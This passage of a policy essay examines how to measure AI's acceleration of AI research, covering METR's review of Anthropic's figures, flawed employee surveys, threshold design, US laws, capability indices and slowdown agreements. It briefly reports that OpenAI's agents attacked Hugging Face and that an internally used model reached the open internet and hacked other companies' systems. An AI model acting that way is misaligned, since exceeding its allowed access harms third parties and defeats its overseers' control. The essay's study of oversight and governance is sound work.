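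METR also reviewed the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. It concluded that the public version understated the speed-up overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR needed access to the underlying data to reach that conclusion.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the doubling. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR concluded that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but could not explain why it lasted.

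METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, though it stresses that this number is very uncertain. It also thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic staff told METR that AI mostly helps human researchers and rarely contributes entirely on its own, although there are signs that this will change soon.

Taken at face value, the claim that AI accounts for 80 percent of the doubling means that the pace would have reached 1.2 times its old level without the extra help from AI, and that AI multiplied it by about 1.7. If AI accounts for only half of the speed-up, the pace would have reached 1.5 times its old level anyway, and AI multiplied it by about 1.3. Both calculations assume that the contributions add up. The share attributed to AI therefore matters nearly as much as the size of the speed-up, and it is much harder to measure.

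Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the share is below half. His objection concerns the computing power researchers use to test ideas, rather than to train finished models. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. The extra experiments would then account for some of the speed-up.

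Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

Labour here includes work by AI as well as by people. If a company doubles both labour and computing power, it makes progress twice as fast. Doubling labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, and doubling computing power alone makes it 1.37 times as fast. To double the pace without more computing power, the company would need about 3.5 times as much labour. Tadepalli says his main result doesn't depend on this exact formula.

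I think he is right that the extra experiments matter, but the disagreement is partly about what to credit. If Anthropic bought more computing power because AI had enabled its researchers to use it, then AI was also an indirect cause of the extra experiments.

The answer still affects policy. Tadepalli thinks his result favours rules restricting computing power for research, and a regulator who credited AI alone might overlook that option. The answer also matters for Anthropic's own rules. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, reads the findings as putting Anthropic past its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

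The staff's own estimates are much higher than METR's. In informal Slack polls, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, The Indian Express reports. That was double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor. Under Greenblatt's formula, for example, 12 times as much labour with no extra computing power would make software progress only about 3.9 times as fast.

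A doubling in a few months would be alarming even if every answer were three times too high, provided the bias had stayed constant. There is little reason to think it did. The people with access to the newest internal model may not be the people who answered about Mythos 5, and they may be more enthusiastic about AI.

Staff may also disagree about what such a multiple means. Under the strict definition in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a fourfold uplift means Anthropic would be indifferent between its current situation and having no AI help but getting four hours of work from every technical employee in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The post calls it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was that useful. An employee thinking only of coding could sincerely give a much higher number.

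Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning on these points. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent figure from the report of about 100 pages that METR submitted. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say which of them depended on redacted material. It admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable concern about publishing the details, but a weaker reason to withhold them from a regulator who can read them in confidence.

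### A survey of 16 employees

METR had already found problems in one of Anthropic's figures that spring. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The model scored too highly on most of the company's autonomy tests for them to be informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

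METR's May 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the survey could not support the conclusion. The survey's lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a probability below 50 percent, so an employee who thought the chance was 1 percent would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 49 percent.

This flaw would ruin a trend as well as a level. Suppose all 16 employees put the probability at 2 percent for one model and at 40 percent for the next. The survey would give the same result both times, so a regulator would see no change. The algebra of constant bias would not apply, because it requires the reported figure to move whenever the true one does.

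The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers. Respondents read that Anthropic would use the results to rule a higher safety level in or out, and they saw the key table labelled as covering abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR also doubted that staff could answer such questions accurately, because its own trials had shown how poorly people estimate AI's effect on their work.

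Five of the 16 employees initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, although it received only summaries of these conversations. But Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so it would have missed mistakes by people whose answers implied less. If it followed up less thoroughly after the next survey, the reported number of worried employees could rise for that reason alone.

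One of the five participants never directly answered the question, yet Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold. METR objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It dropped the objection from an updated version of the review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a key field of research. So Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but its published evidence didn't establish it. METR also criticised the company for considering only full automation. AI that carried out all the experiments while people chose the direction could speed up progress greatly, and a survey about replacing entry-level researchers might not reveal it.

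For later surveys, METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an answer option for probabilities below 1 percent. It also suggested tracking algorithmic efficiency and research spending over time. Both are trends within a single company, and they depend less on what employees believe than survey answers do.

A regulator reading the risk report could not have found most of these flaws, because METR learned the survey's exact wording and the details of the follow-ups from Anthropic privately. Nor could it have found that the August report understated the speed-up. Outside review is therefore more important if each company chooses its own method, because somebody has to check that the method is sensible and stays the same.

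The reviewer's independence matters too. KSL reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models. McCandlish says that METR had complete independence to form its conclusions in the autumn. In the spring, however, Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the whole review. Anthropic didn't use the veto or redact anything, but a company under legal reporting duties should not have that power over its reviewer.

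### What one company's trend leaves open

Even a well-audited trend doesn't show how much of the research was automated to begin with. If AI's share doubles, it could have gone from 2 to 4 percent, with people still doing nearly everything, or from 40 to 80 percent, with AI doing most of the work and human reviewers possibly overwhelmed. If nobody knows a company's *k*, the company can't tell a regulator exactly what AI's share is, although an auditor who samples the work could give a rough estimate.

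A trend at one company also doesn't show whether the cause is inside that company. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures of AI capability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. When a new technique spreads across the industry, every developer's models can improve faster at once. METR could look for such causes in Anthropic's records, but a comparison with other developers would help check the answer. If a company that made little use of AI in its research had sped up as much, automation would be a less convincing explanation. That comparison requires a common scale for models and at least a rough idea of which companies automate more of their research.

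A regulator also cannot tell from one company's records whether a rival prompted the change. If Alder says it cut back human review because Birch was about to overtake it, the regulator needs evidence from Birch to check whether Birch was that close.

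## Does a threshold that applies to every company need comparable figures?

A threshold needs comparable figures when a company's figure alone is enough to impose a burdensome duty on it. If crossing the threshold only starts a review, each company can calculate its figures in its own way, provided that regulators review them all in the same way. The thresholds AI companies have already written for themselves show how hard it is to set one even for a single company.

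### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. The version that took effect on 8 July sets a threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic would reach it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or if AI progress at the company accelerated dramatically, probably because AI was doing more of the research.

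Anthropic would call the acceleration dramatic if its models' overall capabilities improved at least twice as fast as in the company's best earlier period. That period must cover at least three generations of models and come before AI contributed much to the research. The pace must also be double what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI. Automation must plausibly have caused a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

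Anthropic uses "doubling" to mean two years of progress in one. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold in a year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the pace means two ninefold gains in one year, or an 81-fold gain. If computing power still grew only threefold, efficiency would have to grow 27-fold, which is three years of normal gains.

Cotra uses similar reasoning to estimate how much faster researchers would have to work. In a simple model where research labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, tripling the pace of software progress takes about nine times as much labour. She gives a range of four to nine times because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain. In the same model, doubling researchers' productivity would raise the overall pace by only about 20 percent.

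The passage that Chan and colleagues quote from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework concerns how much models help the company's researchers. A threshold based on that help could apply long before one based on overall progress. The baselines also differ, since OpenAI uses 2024 and Anthropic uses its own best period without much AI help, whenever that occurred.

Anthropic revised its definition in April and again in July, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July revision deals with progress that would have slowed without AI. Suppose AI doubles the pace of progress at both invented developers, Alder and Birch. Without AI, Alder would have continued at its old pace, so it now moves twice as fast. Birch is running out of useful training data and would have slowed to half its old pace, so with AI it still moves at its old pace. By Anthropic's definition, only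 Alder has crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's reason is that a steady pace may well continue, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement. That reason fits the threshold's purpose, but a regulator worried about oversight would still want to know about Birch, which may have handed over as much of its research to AI as Alder has.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

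Nobody needs another company's figures to apply Anthropic's threshold to Anthropic, and people still disagree about the result.

According to Rodriguez, Anthropic said in its August risk report that it didn't believe its models had reached the point of dramatic acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed what it calls their early warning threshold.

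That same week, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. On 5 November, McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, he promised that Anthropic would report in the coming weeks on where it stood against its policy. On 6 November, Cotra, who quotes the S-1, concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

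Cotra relies on METR's estimate that progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. But METR wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3, so a threshold of two falls well inside the range of uncertainty.

The choice of baseline could also change the answer. METR compared the recent pace with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, but Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with the company's fastest sustained pace. If Anthropic's fastest earlier sustained pace was 20 percent above METR's baseline, METR's benchmark result of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. On the other hand, AI tools may already have helped Anthropic's researchers in 2025, in which case the pace without AI was lower and the true ratio is higher.

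The rest of the definition supports Cotra, whose "already" is at least as easy to defend as Anthropic's "imminently". Anthropic only has to "observe or expect" a doubled pace, so it can't wait for certainty, and the link to automation need only be plausible. METR also saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, according to the summary Zvi quotes, although it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the investigation.

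A common reporting standard wouldn't settle the dispute, because both sides are discussing the same company. Lawmakers who wrote Anthropic's definition into law would face this uncertainty at every developer and would also have to deal with baselines that differ between developers.

### Same uplift, different baselines

Suppose AI now makes researchers at both Alder and Birch three times as productive as they would be without it. Alder declared its baseline when AI gave it no measurable help. Birch adopted AI sooner, and by the time it declared its baseline, AI had already doubled its researchers' productivity. A law then places a duty on every company whose uplift has doubled since its baseline.

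| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| True uplift at the baseline | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| True uplift now | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Growth since the baseline | 3.0-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Uplift at which the duty begins | 2.0 | 4.0 |

The duty falls on Alder alone, although AI helps both companies equally and both measured their uplift perfectly. A company that expected such a law would have a reason to adopt AI quickly and declare its baseline late. If Alder had delayed adopting AI because it wanted better safeguards first, the law would penalise its caution.

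The unequal treatment might be right for some purposes. If a regulator is worried that people can't adapt fast enough, Alder's threefold rise may be more dangerous, because Birch's reviewers have had longer to get used to working with AI. But if the regulator is worried about how much AI now speeds up research, it has no reason to exempt Birch.

A fixed level, such as an uplift of 2.5, would remove the baseline from the rule but bring back the problem of biased measurement. If Alder's staff overstate their uplift by half and Birch's understate theirs by a fifth, the companies report 4.5 and 2.4, and the duty again falls only on Alder.

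Anthropic faces a version of this problem in its promises about competitors. If it has a model that crosses the threshold, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development as needed. The delay would last until Anthropic could make a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. But Anthropic measures acceleration against its own past, so a rival that had always improved quickly could have an equally capable model without ever doubling its pace. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether such a promise applies.

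### Ways to repair the baseline

Lawmakers could set one baseline year for every company. If the uplift in 2024 was 1.0 at Alder and 1.2 at Birch, today's uplift of 3.0 is a threefold rise at Alder and a 2.5-fold rise at Birch, so a rule triggered by doubling applies to both. This works because AI contributed little at either company in 2024. A later baseline year, when the companies already differed a lot, would recreate the original problem.

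Many companies would have to reconstruct their 2024 figures from memory and old records, and a company founded in 2025 would have none. If the rule concerns the pace of progress, the baseline year may also have been unusually slow. Suppose a company's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 8 points in the baseline year but by 14 points a year in its best earlier stretch. A doubling rule would apply at 16 points a year, barely faster than the company once managed without AI. Anthropic's definition avoids this false alarm by doubling the best earlier pace, which puts the threshold at 28, but it gives each company a different threshold. For a competitor whose best stretch was 10 points a year, the threshold would be 20.

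If fast capability gains are the danger, lawmakers could instead set one threshold for how fast any developer's models improve, such as 25 points a year on the index. The index already puts all developers' models on one scale, so developers would not need to measure their research in the same way. The regulator would need scores for internal models, and would still have to investigate whether automated research or something else had caused a sudden rise.

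An outside assessor with access to Birch's records could correct for a badly chosen baseline. The assessor would see that Birch started at 2.0 and could treat it like Alder. METR's review of the August risk report also shows that an assessor can disagree with a company while still agreeing with it about the overall risk.

Getting the same judgement at every company would be difficult. METR's own staff disagreed about Anthropic, and separate teams at separate companies would probably disagree more. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. At that pace, one team would need more than a year to visit five developers in turn, and its first finding would be out of date before it finished the last visit. A regulator would therefore need several teams working from one definition, with similar access at each company.

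It would also need the power to start a review. Under its current policy, Anthropic must complete a full external review only if it concludes that a model has crossed the research threshold and it redacts important parts of the risk report, so the requirement depends on the company's own judgement. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also approves the choice of reviewers, can request a review at other times, and Anthropic invited METR to do a review without having reached that conclusion. A law could instead require reviews on a set schedule.

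A trigger that describes what AI systems can do needs no baseline. One example is Anthropic's question about whether its models could replace all its researchers. Outside testers could give the same research tasks to every developer's models and apply the same pass mark.

However, the wording would have to refer to a common job, because companies' research staffs differ in size and skill. A model able to replace everyone at Birch might not be able to replace everyone at Alder. A threshold set at full replacement would also be reached late, and Anthropic says it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter duties. Fixed tests can go out of date. Anthropic dropped them from its policy in 2024 because they could miss new risks or indicate danger too early, and it now has to argue its case from whatever evidence is available.

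### What the laws measure

American lawmakers have so far avoided most of these choices. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the think tank Institute for Progress, describes two state laws and three federal bills that bear on AI used inside companies. None of the provisions it describes sets a number for how much research AI may do or how much it may speed up progress.

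| Text | Status in August 2026 | What companies must do, or would have to do | Automation figure required |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | State law | Publish a safety framework that covers internally used models | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | State law, effective January 2027 | Publish a safety framework that covers internally used models | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill, introduced in July 2026 | Explain how they weigh risk before using a model internally, send the government confidential risk summaries and report critical incidents within 72 hours | None described |
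| AI Incident Reporting Act | Federal bill, introduced in June 2026 | Report internal models that show they can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research | None described |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Federal bill, introduced in May 2025 | Respect stronger protections for whistleblowers who report AI security weaknesses, legal violations or dangers to the public | None described |

The state laws leave large gaps even when judged only as safety rules. According to Fist and colleagues, neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose that an internally used model had reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems. SB 53 does protect some employees who report catastrophic dangers, which could include dangers from automated research.

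The AI Incident Reporting Act comes closest to a uniform threshold for automated research. It describes a capability, so companies wouldn't need a baseline or a shared unit. But companies could interpret "materially" very differently. Alder might report a model that saves its engineers a tenth of their time, while Birch might wait for one that saves half. The bill also refers to models that show this ability "when unprompted". Read literally, that could exclude an agent that does a great deal of research when asked.

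Some inconsistency is tolerable in an incident report, because officials use it only to decide where to look. They would have to avoid treating the lack of a report from Birch as evidence that Birch had automated less.

Revenue and training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) are much easier to compare. Companies calculate revenue under accounting rules, and auditors check it. They can calculate compute from the number of chips, their speed, the fraction of that speed they achieve and the length of the training run. For example, 50,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, running at 40 percent of that speed for 60 days, do about 10^26 operations. If the company is unsure whether the chips ran at 35 or 45 percent, its estimate is off by at most about an eighth. By contrast, an automation share can easily double because one rater is slightly more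 generous than another.

However, neither revenue nor compute measures automation. A company with high revenue may let AI do little of its research, and a small developer may automate nearly all of its research with little compute. These figures are therefore better suited to deciding which companies have to report than to deciding when their research has become dangerous.

### Thresholds with voluntary figures

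Fist and colleagues want thresholds that carry consequences, but they don't want the law to force companies to publish automation figures. Their report responds to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development.

The report recommends an if-then arrangement. Policymakers would first specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds after careful analysis. If research exceeded a threshold, the government would encourage shifting computing power and staff towards spreading existing AI more widely, or towards work that makes further automation safer. The report suggests that concrete thresholds could help opponents agree, since part of the dispute over pacing comes from different predictions. Someone who expects automation to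 stall gives up little by accepting a threshold they think nobody will reach.

The same report asks companies to voluntarily publish a long list of figures, including how often people review or correct AI's work on each type of task, how far internal models are ahead of public ones, and how computing power is divided between experiments designed by AI and by people. It treats the commercial objections as manageable. It would limit legal mandates to whistleblower protection and disclosures about risk management, incidents and the documents that describe how models should behave.

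Figures that companies publish voluntarily are an awkward basis for a threshold with consequences. If one company publishes how often its staff review work done by AI and another publishes nothing, officials who rely on public data can act only against the first, which then has a good reason to stop publishing. Such a threshold would conflict with one of the report's own criteria, which is to avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies.

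One possible solution is the report's recommendation that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that evaluates AI models, get at least $84 million a year and the power to place staff inside frontier companies. Those staff could see what happens at Birch as well as at Alder. A threshold based on their findings would no longer reward companies for staying silent, and the published figures could still inform everyone else. The report also favors incentives over prohibitions, which gives companies less to fear from honest reporting.

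### When an equal procedure is enough

Anthropic recommends a common procedure for the whole industry. Every developer whose models cross a capability threshold should make a strong argument that those models are safe, and independent third parties should decide which developers have to do so and whether their arguments are good enough. Each company could support its argument with its own measurements. Anthropic recognises that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, so it also wants countries to harmonise their standards of evidence.

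A law could combine this procedure with each company's own trend. It might require developers above a certain revenue to notify the regulator whenever their automation share rises by half within six months. Alder, whose share went from 40 to 60 percent, and Birch, whose share went from 10 to 15 percent, would both have to notify it. An assessor would then visit each company and ask the same questions about review, safeguards and the pace of progress. If Birch's rise proved harmless, the false alarm would have taken up some staff time. The companies could keep their different counting rules, because the assessor would correct for the differences before anybody imposed a serious duty.

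A limit on automation itself, however, would need figures that are comparable in level. Chan and colleagues mention that policymakers may have to decide whether to require a minimum level of human involvement in AI research. If a law prohibited companies from letting AI do more than half of this research, Alder would violate it and Birch would not, perhaps only because they count differently.

Even then, most companies might not need an exact measurement. Suppose auditors establish that a reported share is always between half and twice the true share. A company that reports 15 percent then has a true share of at most 30 percent, which is below the limit. A company that reports 26 percent could have a true share anywhere from 13 to 52 percent, so an auditor would have to recount its tasks by the common rule.

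## Does watching for a race require ranking the companies?

A government can watch for a race without ranking companies by how much of their research they have automated. It may sometimes want to know which company has the most capable models, but it can already get a rough answer from public benchmark scores.

Race monitoring covers at least four questions, and they need different degrees of comparability.

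| Question | Comparability needed | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Is any company speeding up? | Direction | Each company's own trend |
| Is the gap between companies widening? | Growth, and level on one scale | Scores for the companies' models |
| Who leads? | Level | Scores for the companies' models |
| Is any company cutting safety work to keep up? | None | The company's own trend in safety work, and evidence of why it changed |

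Companies may all speed up at once only because they adopted the same new technique. To call it a race, an official would also need some sign that the companies are reacting to each other, such as an internal memo showing that one of them cut a testing period because of a rival's launch.

### What model scores show

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts every developer's models on one scale, so it can help with the first three questions without any figures on the research itself. The table shows the six developers that scored highest on 1 September 2026, with the best score among each one's released models at two dates. The data come from Epoch AI and don't include OpenAI's GPT-6 models, which came later.

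| Developer | 1 January 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 90% interval for September | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 150.0 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | 13 |
| OpenAI | 155.1 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 | 7 |
| Moonshot | 146.1 | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 | 11 |
| Google DeepMind | 153.1 | 157.1 | 155.2–159.6 | 4 |
| Alibaba | 144.8 | 156.4 | 154.6–158.3 | 12 |
| xAI | 146.9 | 156.2 | 154.5–158.3 | 9 |

These scores can't show whether Anthropic or OpenAI was ahead in September. The gap of 0.8 points is much smaller than the uncertainty in either score, and it equals about three weeks of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year. Epoch AI has since changed its statistical method, and Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says the new one allows direct comparisons between models. That should help with close cases, but an official watching for a race may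 not need to know which company is ahead, because two companies three weeks apart have good reason to worry about each other either way.

Changes in the gaps are a little easier to interpret. OpenAI led Anthropic by about five points in January and had lost that lead by September. Its lead over Moonshot, a Chinese developer, fell from nine points to just over four. Its lead over Google grew from two points to between four and five, but a change that small could be noise or reflect when Google released its models.

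To find out whether one company is speeding up, an official has to compare its progress in two periods. Anthropic's released models gained about 11 points a year between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 that November. From then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, they gained 23 points a year, about twice as fast. If the official counts only the Opus models, the pace rose from about 14 points a year to between 17 and 18, an increase of less than a third. Both calculations show a speed-up, but its size depends on which models the official counts.

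The best score across all developers can hide such a change. Fist and colleagues note that Anthropic's own benchmarking suggested its Mythos models had set a new, steeper trend, while Epoch AI's showed no recent speed-up at the frontier as of August. Both could be right, because Anthropic spent much of that period catching up with OpenAI, and a company can catch up fast without moving the frontier. Somebody watching for a race should therefore plot each developer separately.

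OpenAI reportedly puts its own pace on this outside scale at 16.4 points a year, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 14 for the frontier. This doesn't establish that OpenAI is improving faster than its rivals, because OpenAI's own models set ten of the 13 records from which Epoch AI calculated the frontier trend. OpenAI's measured pace also depends on the starting point. On Epoch AI's scores, it gained about 14 points a year between o1 in December 2024 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, but more than 16 a year when measured from GPT-5 in August 2025.

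Still, this kind of reporting takes a company little effort, and outsiders can check it for any model they can use, whereas they can't check OpenAI's count of agent-workdays.

### A second common scale

On 22 November 2026, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as another measure for comparing developers. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen. It applies to the base model, before the training that teaches it to reason at length or use tools.

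Log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the actual next token. Lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which means it typically gave the right token a 37 percent probability. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, or 40 percent. Pachocki says OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76, or 47 percent, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

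Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, soon reported that the company's MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol (quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). The two scores are comparable because OpenAI let Microsoft use the test set and both companies split text into tokens the same way.

Most developers split text into tokens differently. Suppose Alder's and Birch's models both have a log-perplexity of 0.80, but Alder's tokens average four bytes of text and Birch's average five. Birch's model makes fewer predictions over the same document. In bits per byte, the unit Suleyman suggests for such cases, Alder's score is 0.29 and Birch's is 0.23, so Birch's model is clearly better.

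The choice of test text is harder to correct for. OpenAI's scores come from its internal codebase, and a competitor's model might predict that code badly only because its training data was different. A shared test would need text that no developer had trained on and that favoured none of them.

An official who tracked only perplexity would also miss much of a developer's progress. Zvi points out that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Over the same period, OpenAI's score on the Epoch index rose by 27 points. Most of that progress came from teaching models to reason, which Pachocki acknowledges doesn't lower perplexity.

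### What model scores leave out

Public scores don't cover unreleased models, which mattered in METR's investigation at Anthropic. A regulator could ask each developer to report its internal models' scores confidentially.

Even complete scores wouldn't show how much AI contributed. The perplexity of OpenAI's models has improved steeply in 2026. OpenAI attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only in smaller part to automation, but the perplexity figures can't confirm that explanation. The earlier speed-up that came with reasoning models, which Epoch AI dates to April 2024, began before AI did much of the research.

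To find causes, the official has to look inside each company. For example, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026. OpenAI notes that the rise coincided with greater use of its coding agent, but also that its available computing power had grown significantly. An investigator could try to separate the effects of the two using only OpenAI's records. Google's matching figure would show whether the number had changed there too, but not what caused the rise at OpenAI.

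### Is anyone cutting safety work?

If one fears that a race will make companies careless, the question that matters most is whether each company is cutting back on testing, and answering it requires the least comparison between companies. If Birch halves the time it spends testing models, Alder's testing hours don't make that cut any safer.

OpenAI says the 77 percent growth in its documented safety work was the largest absolute increase of any major research area. The growth came from new hires and transfers, and accelerated after the company's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. This is some evidence against the idea that OpenAI was cutting safety work to keep up, although it comes from the company itself.

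Growth in safety work doesn't show that it is keeping up with capabilities work. Suppose a company spends 100 weeks of staff time on safety and 900 on capabilities. If safety work grows by 77 percent while capabilities work doubles, safety's share falls from 10 percent to about 9. Staff time also leaves out work done by AI agents. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track whether AI is automating safety research as fast as capabilities research, and suggest that tests of AI systems and staff surveys are the easiest ways to start. A company can do both without knowing anything about its competitors.

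A company's motive for reducing its testing is harder to establish than the reduction itself. The company might test less because a rival is close, or because its tests have become more efficient. An investigator would have to read the internal discussion to find out which, though model scores are usually good enough to show how close the rival was.

### Agreeing to slow down

Agreeing to slow a race down might seem to require much more comparison than watching it. According to Fortune (2026), the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier", from AI company employees, concerned the pace of the whole frontier and asked for tools rather than an immediate slowdown. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the employees argue that no company or country can slow things down alone.

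Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, can each slow down or carry on. If both slow down, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one slows down, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. If both carry on, each gets 1. Each company does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, so both carry on and get 1 instead of 3.

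A conditional promise can change this. If each company will resume as soon as the other cheats, cheating brings only the advantage the cheater can gain before anyone notices. The agreement then depends on how quickly the companies can detect a violation. Model scores are too imprecise to reveal a violation quickly. At 14 points a year, a month of cheating would add little more than one point to a score that is uncertain by about three points in either direction, so someone has to check inside the companies.

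Inspectors don't need comparable figures if each company has its own limit. Alder might promise to use no more than 40 percent of its research computing power for experiments designed by AI, while Birch promises to run no more than 10,000 research agents at once. These limits measure different things, but an inspector with access to the right logs can tell whether each company kept its promise.

The companies would need some comparison before they signed. If Birch had never run more than 8,000 agents, its promise would require no cutback, and Alder would want to know that. A company that expected its limit to be set as a cut from its current level would also have a reason to run more agents before signing. Negotiators would need a rough idea of what each side was giving up, which an independent assessor could provide without publishing a ranking.

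Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a mix of separate and common limits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. His first step is to give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to each company. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that these evaluators would check whether each company follows the practices it claims to follow. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has committed his company to the same step.

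Amodei's second step does involve a common measure. Companies in democratic countries would agree on shared safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. If the limit were the same for everyone, they would have to measure progress in the same units. Pachocki wants a similar common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements. No developer would cross the limit until it had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

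But both proposals limit the models. Pachocki says that perplexity could serve as a benchmark regardless of how automated the research is. A company that reached the limit with 1,000 scientists would have to stop at the same point as one that reached it with 1,000 agents. So the parties would have to compare levels or growth in capability. They would need to compare how much AI speeds up their research, which is harder, only if they wanted to limit AI's contribution.

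A single capability measure would leave a loophole. A company could hold its base model at the agreed perplexity and keep improving it through later training, as OpenAI did between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. This is a good reason to combine perplexity with tests of finished models.

### The United States and China

An agreement between governments would depend even more on verification. Fist and colleagues recommend that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and to prepare verification measures. They also want industry and government to build a data center whose use outsiders could fully verify, and intelligence agencies to find ways to monitor foreign computing power without anyone's cooperation. These tools would help check whether a country kept its own limit, without requiring either country to tell the other how much AI speeds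 up its researchers.

Amodei adds a condition that does require a ranking. He says a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, so someone has to know the size of the American lead. Public scores give a rough estimate. The highest-scoring Chinese model in Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K3, came out on 16 July with a score that OpenAI had passed on 5 March. That puts the lead at a little over four months, at least for released models. If American companies stopped while Chinese ones continued at the same pace, they would lose their lead by about the fifth month.

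Amodei acknowledges that verification would remain difficult, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*. The political objections may be even harder to overcome. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", while the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described the proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development. Better measurements of research automation would not resolve either objection.

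### Reasons to look fast and reasons to look slow

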